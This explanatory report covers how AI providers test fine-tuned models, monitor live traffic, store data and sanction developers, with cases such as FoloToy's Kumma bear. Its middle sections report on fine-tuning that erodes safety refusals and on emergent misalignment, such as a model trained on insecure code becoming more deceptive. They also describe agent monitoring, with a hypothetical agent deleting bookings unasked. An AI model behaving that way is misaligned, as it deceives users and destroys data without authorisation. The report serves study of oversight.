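| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

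Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the number of replies with the worst score from about 18 to about 105 out of 330. The model's starting rate differed between the two collections because the researchers used a different system instruction with each.

Mixing 500 safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, into the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training to 19.7%, from 31.8% without them. That was still far above the 5.5% measured before training, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

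Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers sent OpenAI their results before publication, so the figures are weak evidence of how its service performs today. But the underlying problem has persisted in other models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found it in Llama 2 and Mistral models trained on math problems, film-review sentiment or code, and researchers reported it again in slightly newer open models this September.

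Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples and tested it with harmful requests from a benchmark by Qi's team. With full fine-tuning, the share of unsafe replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model, the share after training was 2.4%, but it increased with the size of the training set and reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples. For a Qwen model trained with LoRA, the share rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

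Google's Gemini tuning also uses small add-ons, as does Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab. But LoRA models often produce lower-quality output, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Google Cloud tells customers who tune open models that full fine-tuning has the potential for higher quality. A developer who chose on quality alone could therefore pick full fine-tuning, which did far more damage to safeguards in Guo's experiments.

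The 75.4% figure probably overstates the risk from careful fine-tuning. The team trained on the 100 examples five times, with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches than the official Llama 2 recipe. Qi's team had found that such settings generally do more damage. Guo's full fine-tuning also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a developer who tested the model's general ability would have noticed a problem.

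The damage was easy to repair. Guo and colleagues found that the tuned model still had an internal signal toward refusing, but a stronger signal toward complying overrode it near the output. Training on ten safety examples returned the rate of unsafe replies to zero after the 100-example job, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example job. A provider could add such examples to every customer's file, which would help developers who don't know about the problem.

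#### Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe

The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on the test used. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on grade-school math gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one benchmark and more on another.

Medical models are just as hard to predict. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, two medically trained versions of Qwen scored lower than the originals. The smaller model fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found fewer safety violations in the medical version in seven of the 14 pairs.

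A provider therefore can't tell from the subject of the training data whether a fine-tuned model will be safe, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. If the boiler company retrains its assistant with a few new repair conversations, the assistant needs to be tested again.

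### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the model still refuses dangerous requests. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusals and objects to reporting a single failure rate, because the rate doesn't show how a model fails.

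Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the team had picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 that it had registered in advance, so 6% is the fairer estimate. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code.

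The effect is less common than the early reports might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A DeepSeek model wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

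A test made up of harmful requests could miss this, because the sentence doesn't ask for anything harmful. In GPT-4o, deception increased the most, by 23.1 percentage points, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has a category for it. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's parameters, so the researchers must have fine-tuned it through a provider's service. The provider let them use the resulting model, so unless it made an exception for them, the model had passed whatever checks applied at the time.

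Developers can reduce this risk by training less. In most of the open-model cases, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the side effects appeared, so stopping early avoided them with little loss of task performance. OpenAI saves a copy of the model only after each full pass through the data, which may be too late. Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its original value, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

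Providers could do more because they run the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces this misalignment to a pattern that exists inside the model before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during training, which a developer who only uploads a file to an API can't do, cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a provider asks a tuned model 300 risky questions and finds no harmful answers. The model's true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in 300 tries. If the true rate is p, and each question is an independent draw, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

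(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would therefore have about a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If customers had 1,000 equally risky conversations with it, about 10 would produce harmful answers. The actual number of harmful answers may well be lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

A quick way to estimate the bound is to divide 3 by the number of questions.

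| Questions asked, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 1,000 risky conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row applies to a single category of harm in the 2023 study, which had 30 questions per category. A model that gave no harmful answers to the 30 fraud questions could still help with nearly one fraud request in ten.

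A clean test is good evidence against serious damage. A model that failed 5% of the time would have about a one in five million chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. The 75.4% rate that Guo's team measured would show up within the first few questions.

Passing a provider's test is weaker evidence than completing it with no failures, because providers' thresholds allow some failures. If a provider tolerated 5 bad answers in 300, a model that just passed could have a true failure rate of up to about 3.5% in risky conversations. Developers can't calculate this for their own models unless they know the number of questions and failures. Publishing both would take providers little effort, although a published limit might encourage some developers to aim just below it.

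The software that marks the answers also makes mistakes. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 replies, they agreed only moderately. If the marking software missed one harmful answer in five, the bound for a clean test of 300 questions would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. A longer test would more than make up for this small increase.

A much bigger problem is that the calculation applies only to the kinds of conversation the provider tested. If none of the 300 questions mentions gas, a perfect score puts no useful limit on how often the boiler assistant gives dangerous advice about gas, even if the provider adds another 3,000 questions about hate speech.

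The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to game the test. Determined attackers can sometimes defeat providers' checks, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that no existing safeguard could guarantee that they would fail.

### Wrongly rejected jobs

On the providers' forums, developers complain more about harmless jobs that fail than about dangerous ones that pass. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The model passed OpenAI's safety tests, but when the developer later repeated the job with the same data and settings, the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was OpenAI's.

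Training files cause similar trouble. The developer who started the *Fine-tuning blocked* thread had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation tool, at a very sensitive setting, and found nothing. OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. Another developer in the thread complained of investing time and money in a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer with the same problem asked whether OpenAI screened training files more strictly than the public tool did, or whether risk accumulated across a whole file.

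Azure customers have had the same experience. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Microsoft's screen found violence in a file that OpenAI's tool had not flagged. The two companies' tools may have different thresholds for violence, so a developer can't use one to predict the other's result.

These posts can't show how often providers wrongly reject a job. People rarely post when everything works, and forum readers can't inspect the files. Some of the rejections may have been correct.

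Chance could also explain some of the inconsistency. Suppose a provider allows 5 bad answers in 300, and a model's true failure rate is 1.7%, an average of 5 in 300. The model would pass about six times in ten. A longer test would treat borderline models more consistently. A stricter limit would reject more good models without making the results for borderline ones more consistent. If the provider allowed no bad answers, a model with a true failure rate of only 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time.

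Wrongful rejections can make products less safe. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a company training a classifier. Microsoft's screen flagged 70 items for violence, but the classifier needed those examples. The company already had Microsoft's approval to adjust its content filters for live use, but this did not help with training. Safety examples could be flagged too, since each one contains a harmful request.

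Developers may also remove useful material to get a job accepted. One who posted in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* had cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15, deleting some lines by hand because they mentioned politics. OpenAI accepted the shorter file, but nobody had shown that the deleted lines were dangerous or that the remaining 15 were enough to train a good model. An error message identifying the offending lines would have helped. Microsoft's sometimes does this, according to errors that customers have posted.

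### Harms that general categories miss

The providers' categories describe content that would be harmful in almost any product, but many products can also do harm with text that looks innocent. A math tutor might teach children to add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The lesson contains no hate, violence or sexual content, but a child who trusted it would get fraction problems wrong.

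Wrong dosage advice is more dangerous and almost as hard to detect. Suppose a pharmacy assistant recommends 50 milligrams of a drug when the correct dose is 5. OpenAI has a category for advice that violates its policies, and its test might flag the assistant for recommending a dose at all, but then it would flag the correct dose too. To tell the two apart, the test would need the correct dose for that drug and patient.

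Errors in the training data can cause this kind of harm. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested versions of GPT-4o trained on various mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The original model gave no dangerous answers to the test questions on health, law and finance. The trained versions came close to matching its safety and performance only if at least 90% of their training answers were correct, and even then they often gave fewer excellent answers. If the boiler company trained its assistant on 500 old repair conversations, that threshold would allow at most 50 with bad advice. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes checking whether training answers are correct.

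Microsoft and OpenAI also test a tuned model before the developer can deploy it, so the result can't reflect the manuals and warnings that will accompany the model in the finished app.

Developers therefore have to cover these harms in the evaluations that OpenAI tells them to run. The boiler company, unlike OpenAI, has the manuals and engineers needed to judge an answer about a smell of gas.

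## How do providers monitor live use and move from a warning to a ban?

Once a product is live, the provider can examine what people ask it, mostly with automatic classifiers that look mainly for requests and replies that break the usage policy. If the classifiers find enough violations, the provider warns the developer, then restricts the account, and can eventually close it.

### From a flagged request to a lost model

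Suppose someone asks the assistant in the boiler company's app how to make a poisonous gas. The system instruction limits the assistant to boilers, so it will probably refuse, but OpenAI's classifiers still score the request.

OpenAI sorts each request into a risk level. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI's instructions describe this procedure for GPT-5, but the sample code in them now calls a GPT-6.1 model, so the procedure presumably covers newer models too.

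The boiler company therefore has about a week to find out who is sending the requests and stop them. If the warning goes to an engineer who has left, the company may not learn of the problem until its assistant stops answering.

OpenAI has a separate procedure for cybersecurity. When suspicious traffic to certain models passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews the activity. The suspension here appears to last seven days, because OpenAI tells developers who need access back sooner to contact support. OpenAI warns that it is still calibrating these safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

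Waiting for repeated flags makes sense because dangerous requests are rare, so most flags can be wrong. Suppose an app sends 100,000 requests a day, five of them dangerous. If a classifier caught four of the five but also flagged one in 1,000 harmless requests, it would produce about 104 flags a day, and only four would be correct.

Like the tests of fine-tuned models, these classifiers would probably miss bad advice about a gas leak.

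OpenAI has a newer check for mistakes by the model itself, but it applies only when the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the boiler assistant began deleting bookings without being asked, OpenAI might stop the conversation and alert the company. The review runs separately from the agent's work, so some bookings might already be gone. OpenAI says a flag from this system doesn't establish that anyone broke a policy.

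### How safety identifiers work

To make a safety identifier, a developer hashes the customer's username or email address, which turns it into a code that stays the same for that customer but hides the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a code for the session. The developer has to send the identifier separately to each OpenAI interface it uses.

Identifiers let OpenAI act against a single user. Its mildest measure is a delay. Apps usually display a reply as the model generates it, but OpenAI may hold back the reply to a suspicious user while it runs more checks. If the reply fails those checks, the user sees none of it.

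When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has violated its policies, it blocks that person's identifier from its models. It currently does this for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a mistaken block is hard to undo. OpenAI also expects developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is difficult for an app without a login.

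OpenAI can notify the developer's software about these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference, each notice includes the user's identifier, the time, and the type of notice (warning or deactivation). It also has a field for the reason, which OpenAI may leave empty.

In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may suspend a developer's entire organization if the developer sends no identifiers and OpenAI can't single out a user. OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it suspends a single user, but doesn't make the same promise for an organization without identifiers.

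Identifiers make flags more informative. In the example of 100,000 requests, the false flags would fall on many people. Three flags on one identifier would be strong evidence of misuse if false flags were random, because a harmless user who sent 20 requests would have only about a one in a million chance of receiving three or more. But classifiers' mistakes aren't random. A chemistry teacher who asks 20 questions about toxic gases may set off the same classifier repeatedly, and a human reviewer would have to distinguish those questions from misuse.

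### Sanctions at Anthropic, Google and Amazon

Anthropic publishes less about its enforcement steps. Its usage policy allows it to warn a customer or to slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. Its real-time safeguards may also block an individual reply, but Anthropic says a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* adds that the company bases warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating behavior across the whole account. It doesn't specify whether a threshold is a number of violations or a share of requests, which matters to large developers. If one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, an app with 10,000 requests a day will have one violation a day, while an app with 10 million will have 1,000. A fixed number would make the larger app more likely to get a warning, even though both apps' users break the rules at the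 same rate.

According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, as it stood in February 2026, Google may first email a developer using the Gemini API to understand the product and discuss how to bring it into compliance. It may then limit or suspend access. As a last resort, for serious violations, it may permanently close the developer's access to Gemini "and other Google services". A small company that also runs its email and documents on Google could lose those as well as its chatbot.

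When AWS's systems find a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask how the customer uses Amazon Bedrock and whether that use complies with the terms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a customer that doesn't respond can lose access to a model or to all of Bedrock. Even developers who follow the terms therefore need someone to read that inbox.

### What providers store, and who can read it

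Providers usually keep requests and replies for about a month. By default, OpenAI stores them with the classifiers' results for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes ordinary API traffic within 30 days but can keep text flagged by its classifiers for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore have an unfavorable score on file five years after deleting the text needed to check it.

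Google has different rules for its two sales channels. It keeps all Gemini API traffic for 55 days. On Google Cloud, it may store prompts to most Gemini models for up to 90 days, but only if a classifier finds something suspicious. The rules for other models are stricter, as Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains.

| Service | What the company stores | For how long | When its staff may read it |
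|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, replies, classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | No general rule stated; human review before suspending a single user in cybersecurity cases |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | For the most capable models, in controlled cases such as a flag |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context, replies | 55 days | After a flag, or if a project is consistently suspicious |
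| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days | After a flag |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and the main GPT models | All prompts and replies | Up to 30 days | After a flag |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI models except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated analysis |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | After a flag |

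Amazon generally doesn't store customers' text, but it makes exceptions for Claude Fable and OpenAI's closed models. It doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic or OpenAI. Google Cloud customers, by contrast, must agree to share their Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

How closely a provider watches a developer also depends on the developer's contract. Customers with a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default from both storage and human review for most Gemini models, while a small start-up that accepts the online terms is not exempt, even if its product is safer.

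### Zero data retention and its limits

Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's requests and replies after answering them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they often have strict rules about who may see client information. OpenAI grants it only to customers it approves, and those customers become responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

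Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't qualify for zero retention. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and training jobs until the customer deletes them. If the boiler company trains a model on old repair conversations, it has to delete those conversations itself, even if it has a zero-retention agreement for its live traffic.

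On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for use of its most powerful models, even by customers with zero-retention agreements. Its *Covered Models* lists the affected models, and the latest two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were added on November 9. The rule applies on every platform that sells these models, but not to older Claude models. A developer with zero retention who tries to use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API gets an error, but can turn on storage for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

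Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each message is read on its own. Anthropic says that, to protect customers' privacy, only a small group of approved reviewers can read the stored text, and a log they can't alter records each access.

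This is a good argument for storing the text somewhere, but the provider doesn't have to hold it. On August 19, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention for its frontier models and previewed a way to monitor them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's logging requirement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the method, Private Safety Processing. The text stays on systems the customer controls, and OpenAI's software searches related conversations for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

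OpenAI can still withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it gives written notice in advance. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted form, excluded from human review unless the law requires such review. It may also keep text that its classifiers flag, and have staff read it, if it considers storage reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

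Anthropic announced a similar system less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported it on September 1, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the details. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse and stolen credentials and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, many of whom had difficulty using models that required data storage.

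Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for internal business applications. The boiler company's app serves the public, so it probably wouldn't qualify. On Amazon Bedrock, the temporary arrangement ends on December 31, 2026.

Sending alerts to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's credentials, since both the customer and Anthropic want to stop the theft. It is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer would be reviewing evidence of its own misuse. Anthropic reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by still running its real-time classifiers on this traffic and being able to withdraw zero retention from customers who misuse the model.

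### Notice and appeal

OpenAI tells developers to check the warning or closure email for the reason and the next steps. They can appeal through a link in that email, or through a form if they can't find it. OpenAI asks them to include their organization's ID, relevant facts about their activity, and why they think the decision was wrong. It doesn't guarantee that it will restore the account.

Customers banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, which they can open only after logging in with the banned account. If Anthropic has put a whole organization on hold, a member in good standing can request a review. Customers must dispute warnings by email. Google says it will include an appeal link when it contacts a developer about a suspension or closure.

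None of this guidance commits OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to a deadline for deciding an appeal. Anthropic says its replies are taking longer than normal. The lack of a deadline matters most for short suspensions. If OpenAI suspends a security company for seven days and takes eight days to decide its appeal, a successful appeal comes too late to shorten the suspension.

Few appeals to Anthropic succeed. The company received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures cover all kinds of accounts, including consumer ones, so the rate for API developers could be quite different. The low rate could mean that most bans were correct or that reviewers rarely changed their minds, and the totals don't show which.

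Developers also have little contractual protection against a sudden suspension. Anthropic's Commercial Terms allow it to suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any user is violating its rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to warn the customer first. It also excludes liability for losses that a suspension causes, including lost profits, according to a second *Provision record* (2026), which covers the terms as of May 2026. If Anthropic wrongly suspended the boiler company in January, the boiler company would probably have to bear the cost of a week of missed bookings.

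OpenAI's older terms gave customers slightly more protection, promising "reasonable efforts" to notify them before a suspension. But a provider could meet that standard by emailing them an hour beforehand, and it would have good reason to act without notice if someone were using the account to attack a hospital. Providers could reserve immediate suspension for emergencies like this and give other developers a fixed period to respond.

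### Warnings that don't identify the request

Some developers complain that they can't fix a problem because the provider won't tell them what it was. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool to export customers' account records from the developer's own software. About a day after finishing, the developer received an automated warning for cyber abuse.

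The developer appealed and explained the project. According to the post, OpenAI didn't say which prompt broke the policy, which part it broke, or what to avoid in future, and it didn't withdraw the warning. The developer was asking for those details rather than weaker enforcement. Someone apparently from OpenAI later replied in the thread that this was useful feedback and promised to pass it on, but gave no timeline.

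Forum readers can't check whether the warning was wrong, and OpenAI has also withheld the details needed to check from a developer whose access it restored. In a February 2025 support email that appears in *Urgent response to API policy warning need clarification*, OpenAI wrote that it "can't provide specific details about the requests that triggered the warning". It instead listed possible causes that cover almost anything that could go wrong, including harmful content, something a user had typed, and a lack of filters in the developer's software.

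OpenAI didn't explain in the email why it couldn't be more specific. A likely reason is that precise explanations would help malicious customers learn what the classifiers detect. Privacy may be another reason, at least for customers with zero retention, because OpenAI's staff may not have the text. OpenAI tells customers who use Private Safety Processing to investigate alerts with their own records, and lets them share relevant text in an appeal.

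When OpenAI suspects that an agent has made a mistake, it already includes the request ID in its alert to the developer, who can then look up the request in its own logs without OpenAI repeating the text. The records OpenAI sends about misuse by an end user include the person's identifier but no request ID. The boiler company would learn which customer caused the warning, but might have to read months of that customer's chats to find out why.

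Adding the request ID would help honest developers correct their products and contest mistakes. It would also give dishonest ones some information about the classifiers, so OpenAI might want to offer it only to organizations whose identity it has verified.

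## What does the record of enforcement show?

Providers rarely announce that they have sanctioned a developer, so outsiders have to rely on a few cases that reached the press, Anthropic's totals of banned accounts, and researchers' tests of products. The most fully documented public case is that of FoloToy, the Singapore toymaker that OpenAI suspended in November 2025.

### The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy's Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker, a microphone and an internet connection. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could pick another company's model on a web page. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the US PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, along with two other talking toys, Curio's Grok and Miko 3.

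The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. In short exchanges about sex, drugs and violence, all three toys tended to dodge the question or refer the child to an adult. Kumma was the least consistent. Running on GPT-4o, it named likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult.

Conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour went much worse. Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced explicit ideas that the researchers hadn't raised. The researchers thought a child was unlikely to phrase the same questions as they did. They presented the answers only as a sample because the toys responded differently each time, so the test can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations,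 so FoloToy could have known to test for this.

Kumma's step-by-step explanation of how to light a match came from Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral, not from OpenAI's model. Press coverage tended to obscure this distinction. OPB, for example, mentioned the matches when explaining why OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. Cutting off OpenAI's model would not have stopped an owner from selecting Mistral's and getting the same instructions.

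Curio's toy Grok kept to firmer limits, even in long conversations. The researchers couldn't establish which model it ran on, but Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, so it may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, Curio's own safeguards probably explain much of the difference.

#### Suspension and return

PIRG published its findings on November 13. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies and did not disclose the terms, according to Harding. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma but then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, Futurism reported.

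PIRG, a campaign group, found this violation. OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for policy violations, and the GPT-4o conversations, including the long ones PIRG's testers held, went through those services. OpenAI's classifiers may have flagged some of them, but OpenAI suspended the account only after PIRG published its report.

FoloToy resumed sales on November 24, ten days after the suspension. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the company's audit took a week. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* lists stricter content rules, tighter limits on topics, and server safeguards that owners can't change. It accurately describes the pause in sales as "a choice" and not a regulatory requirement, but omits OpenAI's suspension.

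When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks, Harding reports, and FoloToy quotes PIRG's description of it as "better behaved". PIRG had publicized these faults, so FoloToy had the most reason to fix them. US senators still had questions about how the company handled children's data. They wrote to FoloToy in December and, according to a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), asked for clarification in February.

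#### Which model the bear uses now

It is less clear whether FoloToy regained access to OpenAI's models. After sales resumed, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, among the options on Kumma's web page. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", the model that had caused the trouble. AFP, also citing the website, reported that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

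According to the headline of Landymore's article, OpenAI restored access, but neither company confirmed this at the time. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, even though FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. By OpenAI's account, it never restored access, and Kumma came back without permission to use its models.

FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have. It may have opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, as Landymore suggests in a later article. If it used an open-weight model, the advertisement would still be false, because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight. A reseller or other intermediary could also have supplied the real GPT-5.1 without OpenAI knowing which toy was using it.

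### Sanctions for politics, weapons and competition

OpenAI has also enforced its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. In January 2024, it suspended Delphi, a start-up whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a group supporting his campaign. The suspension came shortly after The Washington Post reported on the bot, and Delphi took it offline.

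A year later, OpenAI told an engineer to stop using its technology in a motorized rifle that aimed and fired on spoken commands. Videos of the device had spread widely online. OpenAI told reporters that it had identified the violation before they asked about it, but that statement doesn't show whether its classifiers flagged the traffic or an employee saw the videos.

OpenAI is the largest customer known to have lost access. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude's coding tools, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute was about competition, so it has little bearing on how Anthropic treats a customer with an unsafe product.

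| Developer | Cause | Who found it | Was the sanction reversed? | Did the product change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy, toymaker | Sexual and dangerous content in a toy | Campaign group | No, according to OpenAI in March 2026 | Yes, PIRG found it better behaved |
| Delphi, start-up | Political campaigning and impersonation | Journalists reported it first | Not publicly known | Delphi took the bot offline |
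| Engineer with a motorized rifle | Weapon | OpenAI, by its own account | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI, as a customer of Anthropic | Use by a competitor | Apparently Anthropic | Partly, with access kept for benchmarking and safety tests | Not a safety case |

The clearest reversal is the February 2025 case in which OpenAI restored a developer's access without identifying the requests that prompted its warning. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developer had fixed a problem or never had one.

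Journalists and campaigners probably feature more in the published cases than in enforcement as a whole, because they publicize what they find, while a provider that detects a violation itself usually deals with it by email. The Delphi and FoloToy cases are good evidence that a provider can miss a violation until somebody else exposes it, but not of how often this happens.

### Anthropic's ban totals

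For each six-month period, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received, and how many bans it overturned on appeal. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2025 and later editions, most recently 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
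|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from one in 30 to roughly one in nine or ten. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them, but the totals don't show which.

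The number of wrongful bans is also very uncertain. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, there were 42,000 in the first half of 2026. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. However, some innocent customers will have opened an account with another provider instead of appealing.

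Anthropic doesn't separate developers from consumers in these counts of banned accounts. A banned account could belong to a company with a million users or to someone who used Claude once. The counts also combine bans for different reasons, including creating an account in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. One person who creates thousands of fake accounts could add thousands of bans to the total, while a suspended toymaker might add one.

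Anthropic's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover enforcement and complaint handling for certain features of Claude.ai, its own website, but not for products that developers build on the API.

Anthropic could make the totals more useful by counting API organizations separately and breaking that count down by safety violations, payment or location problems, and breaches of its competition rules. It could also publish the number of warnings it issues. If 1,000 developers received a warning and 950 corrected their products, a count of bans would include at most 50 of them.

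### An audit of 782 custom chatbots

Measuring how often products break the rules requires testing products that nobody has complained about. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people configure inside ChatGPT with instructions, documents and connections to other software. Makers can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI first reviews each one using automated and manual checks, so they get more scrutiny before release than most products built on the API.

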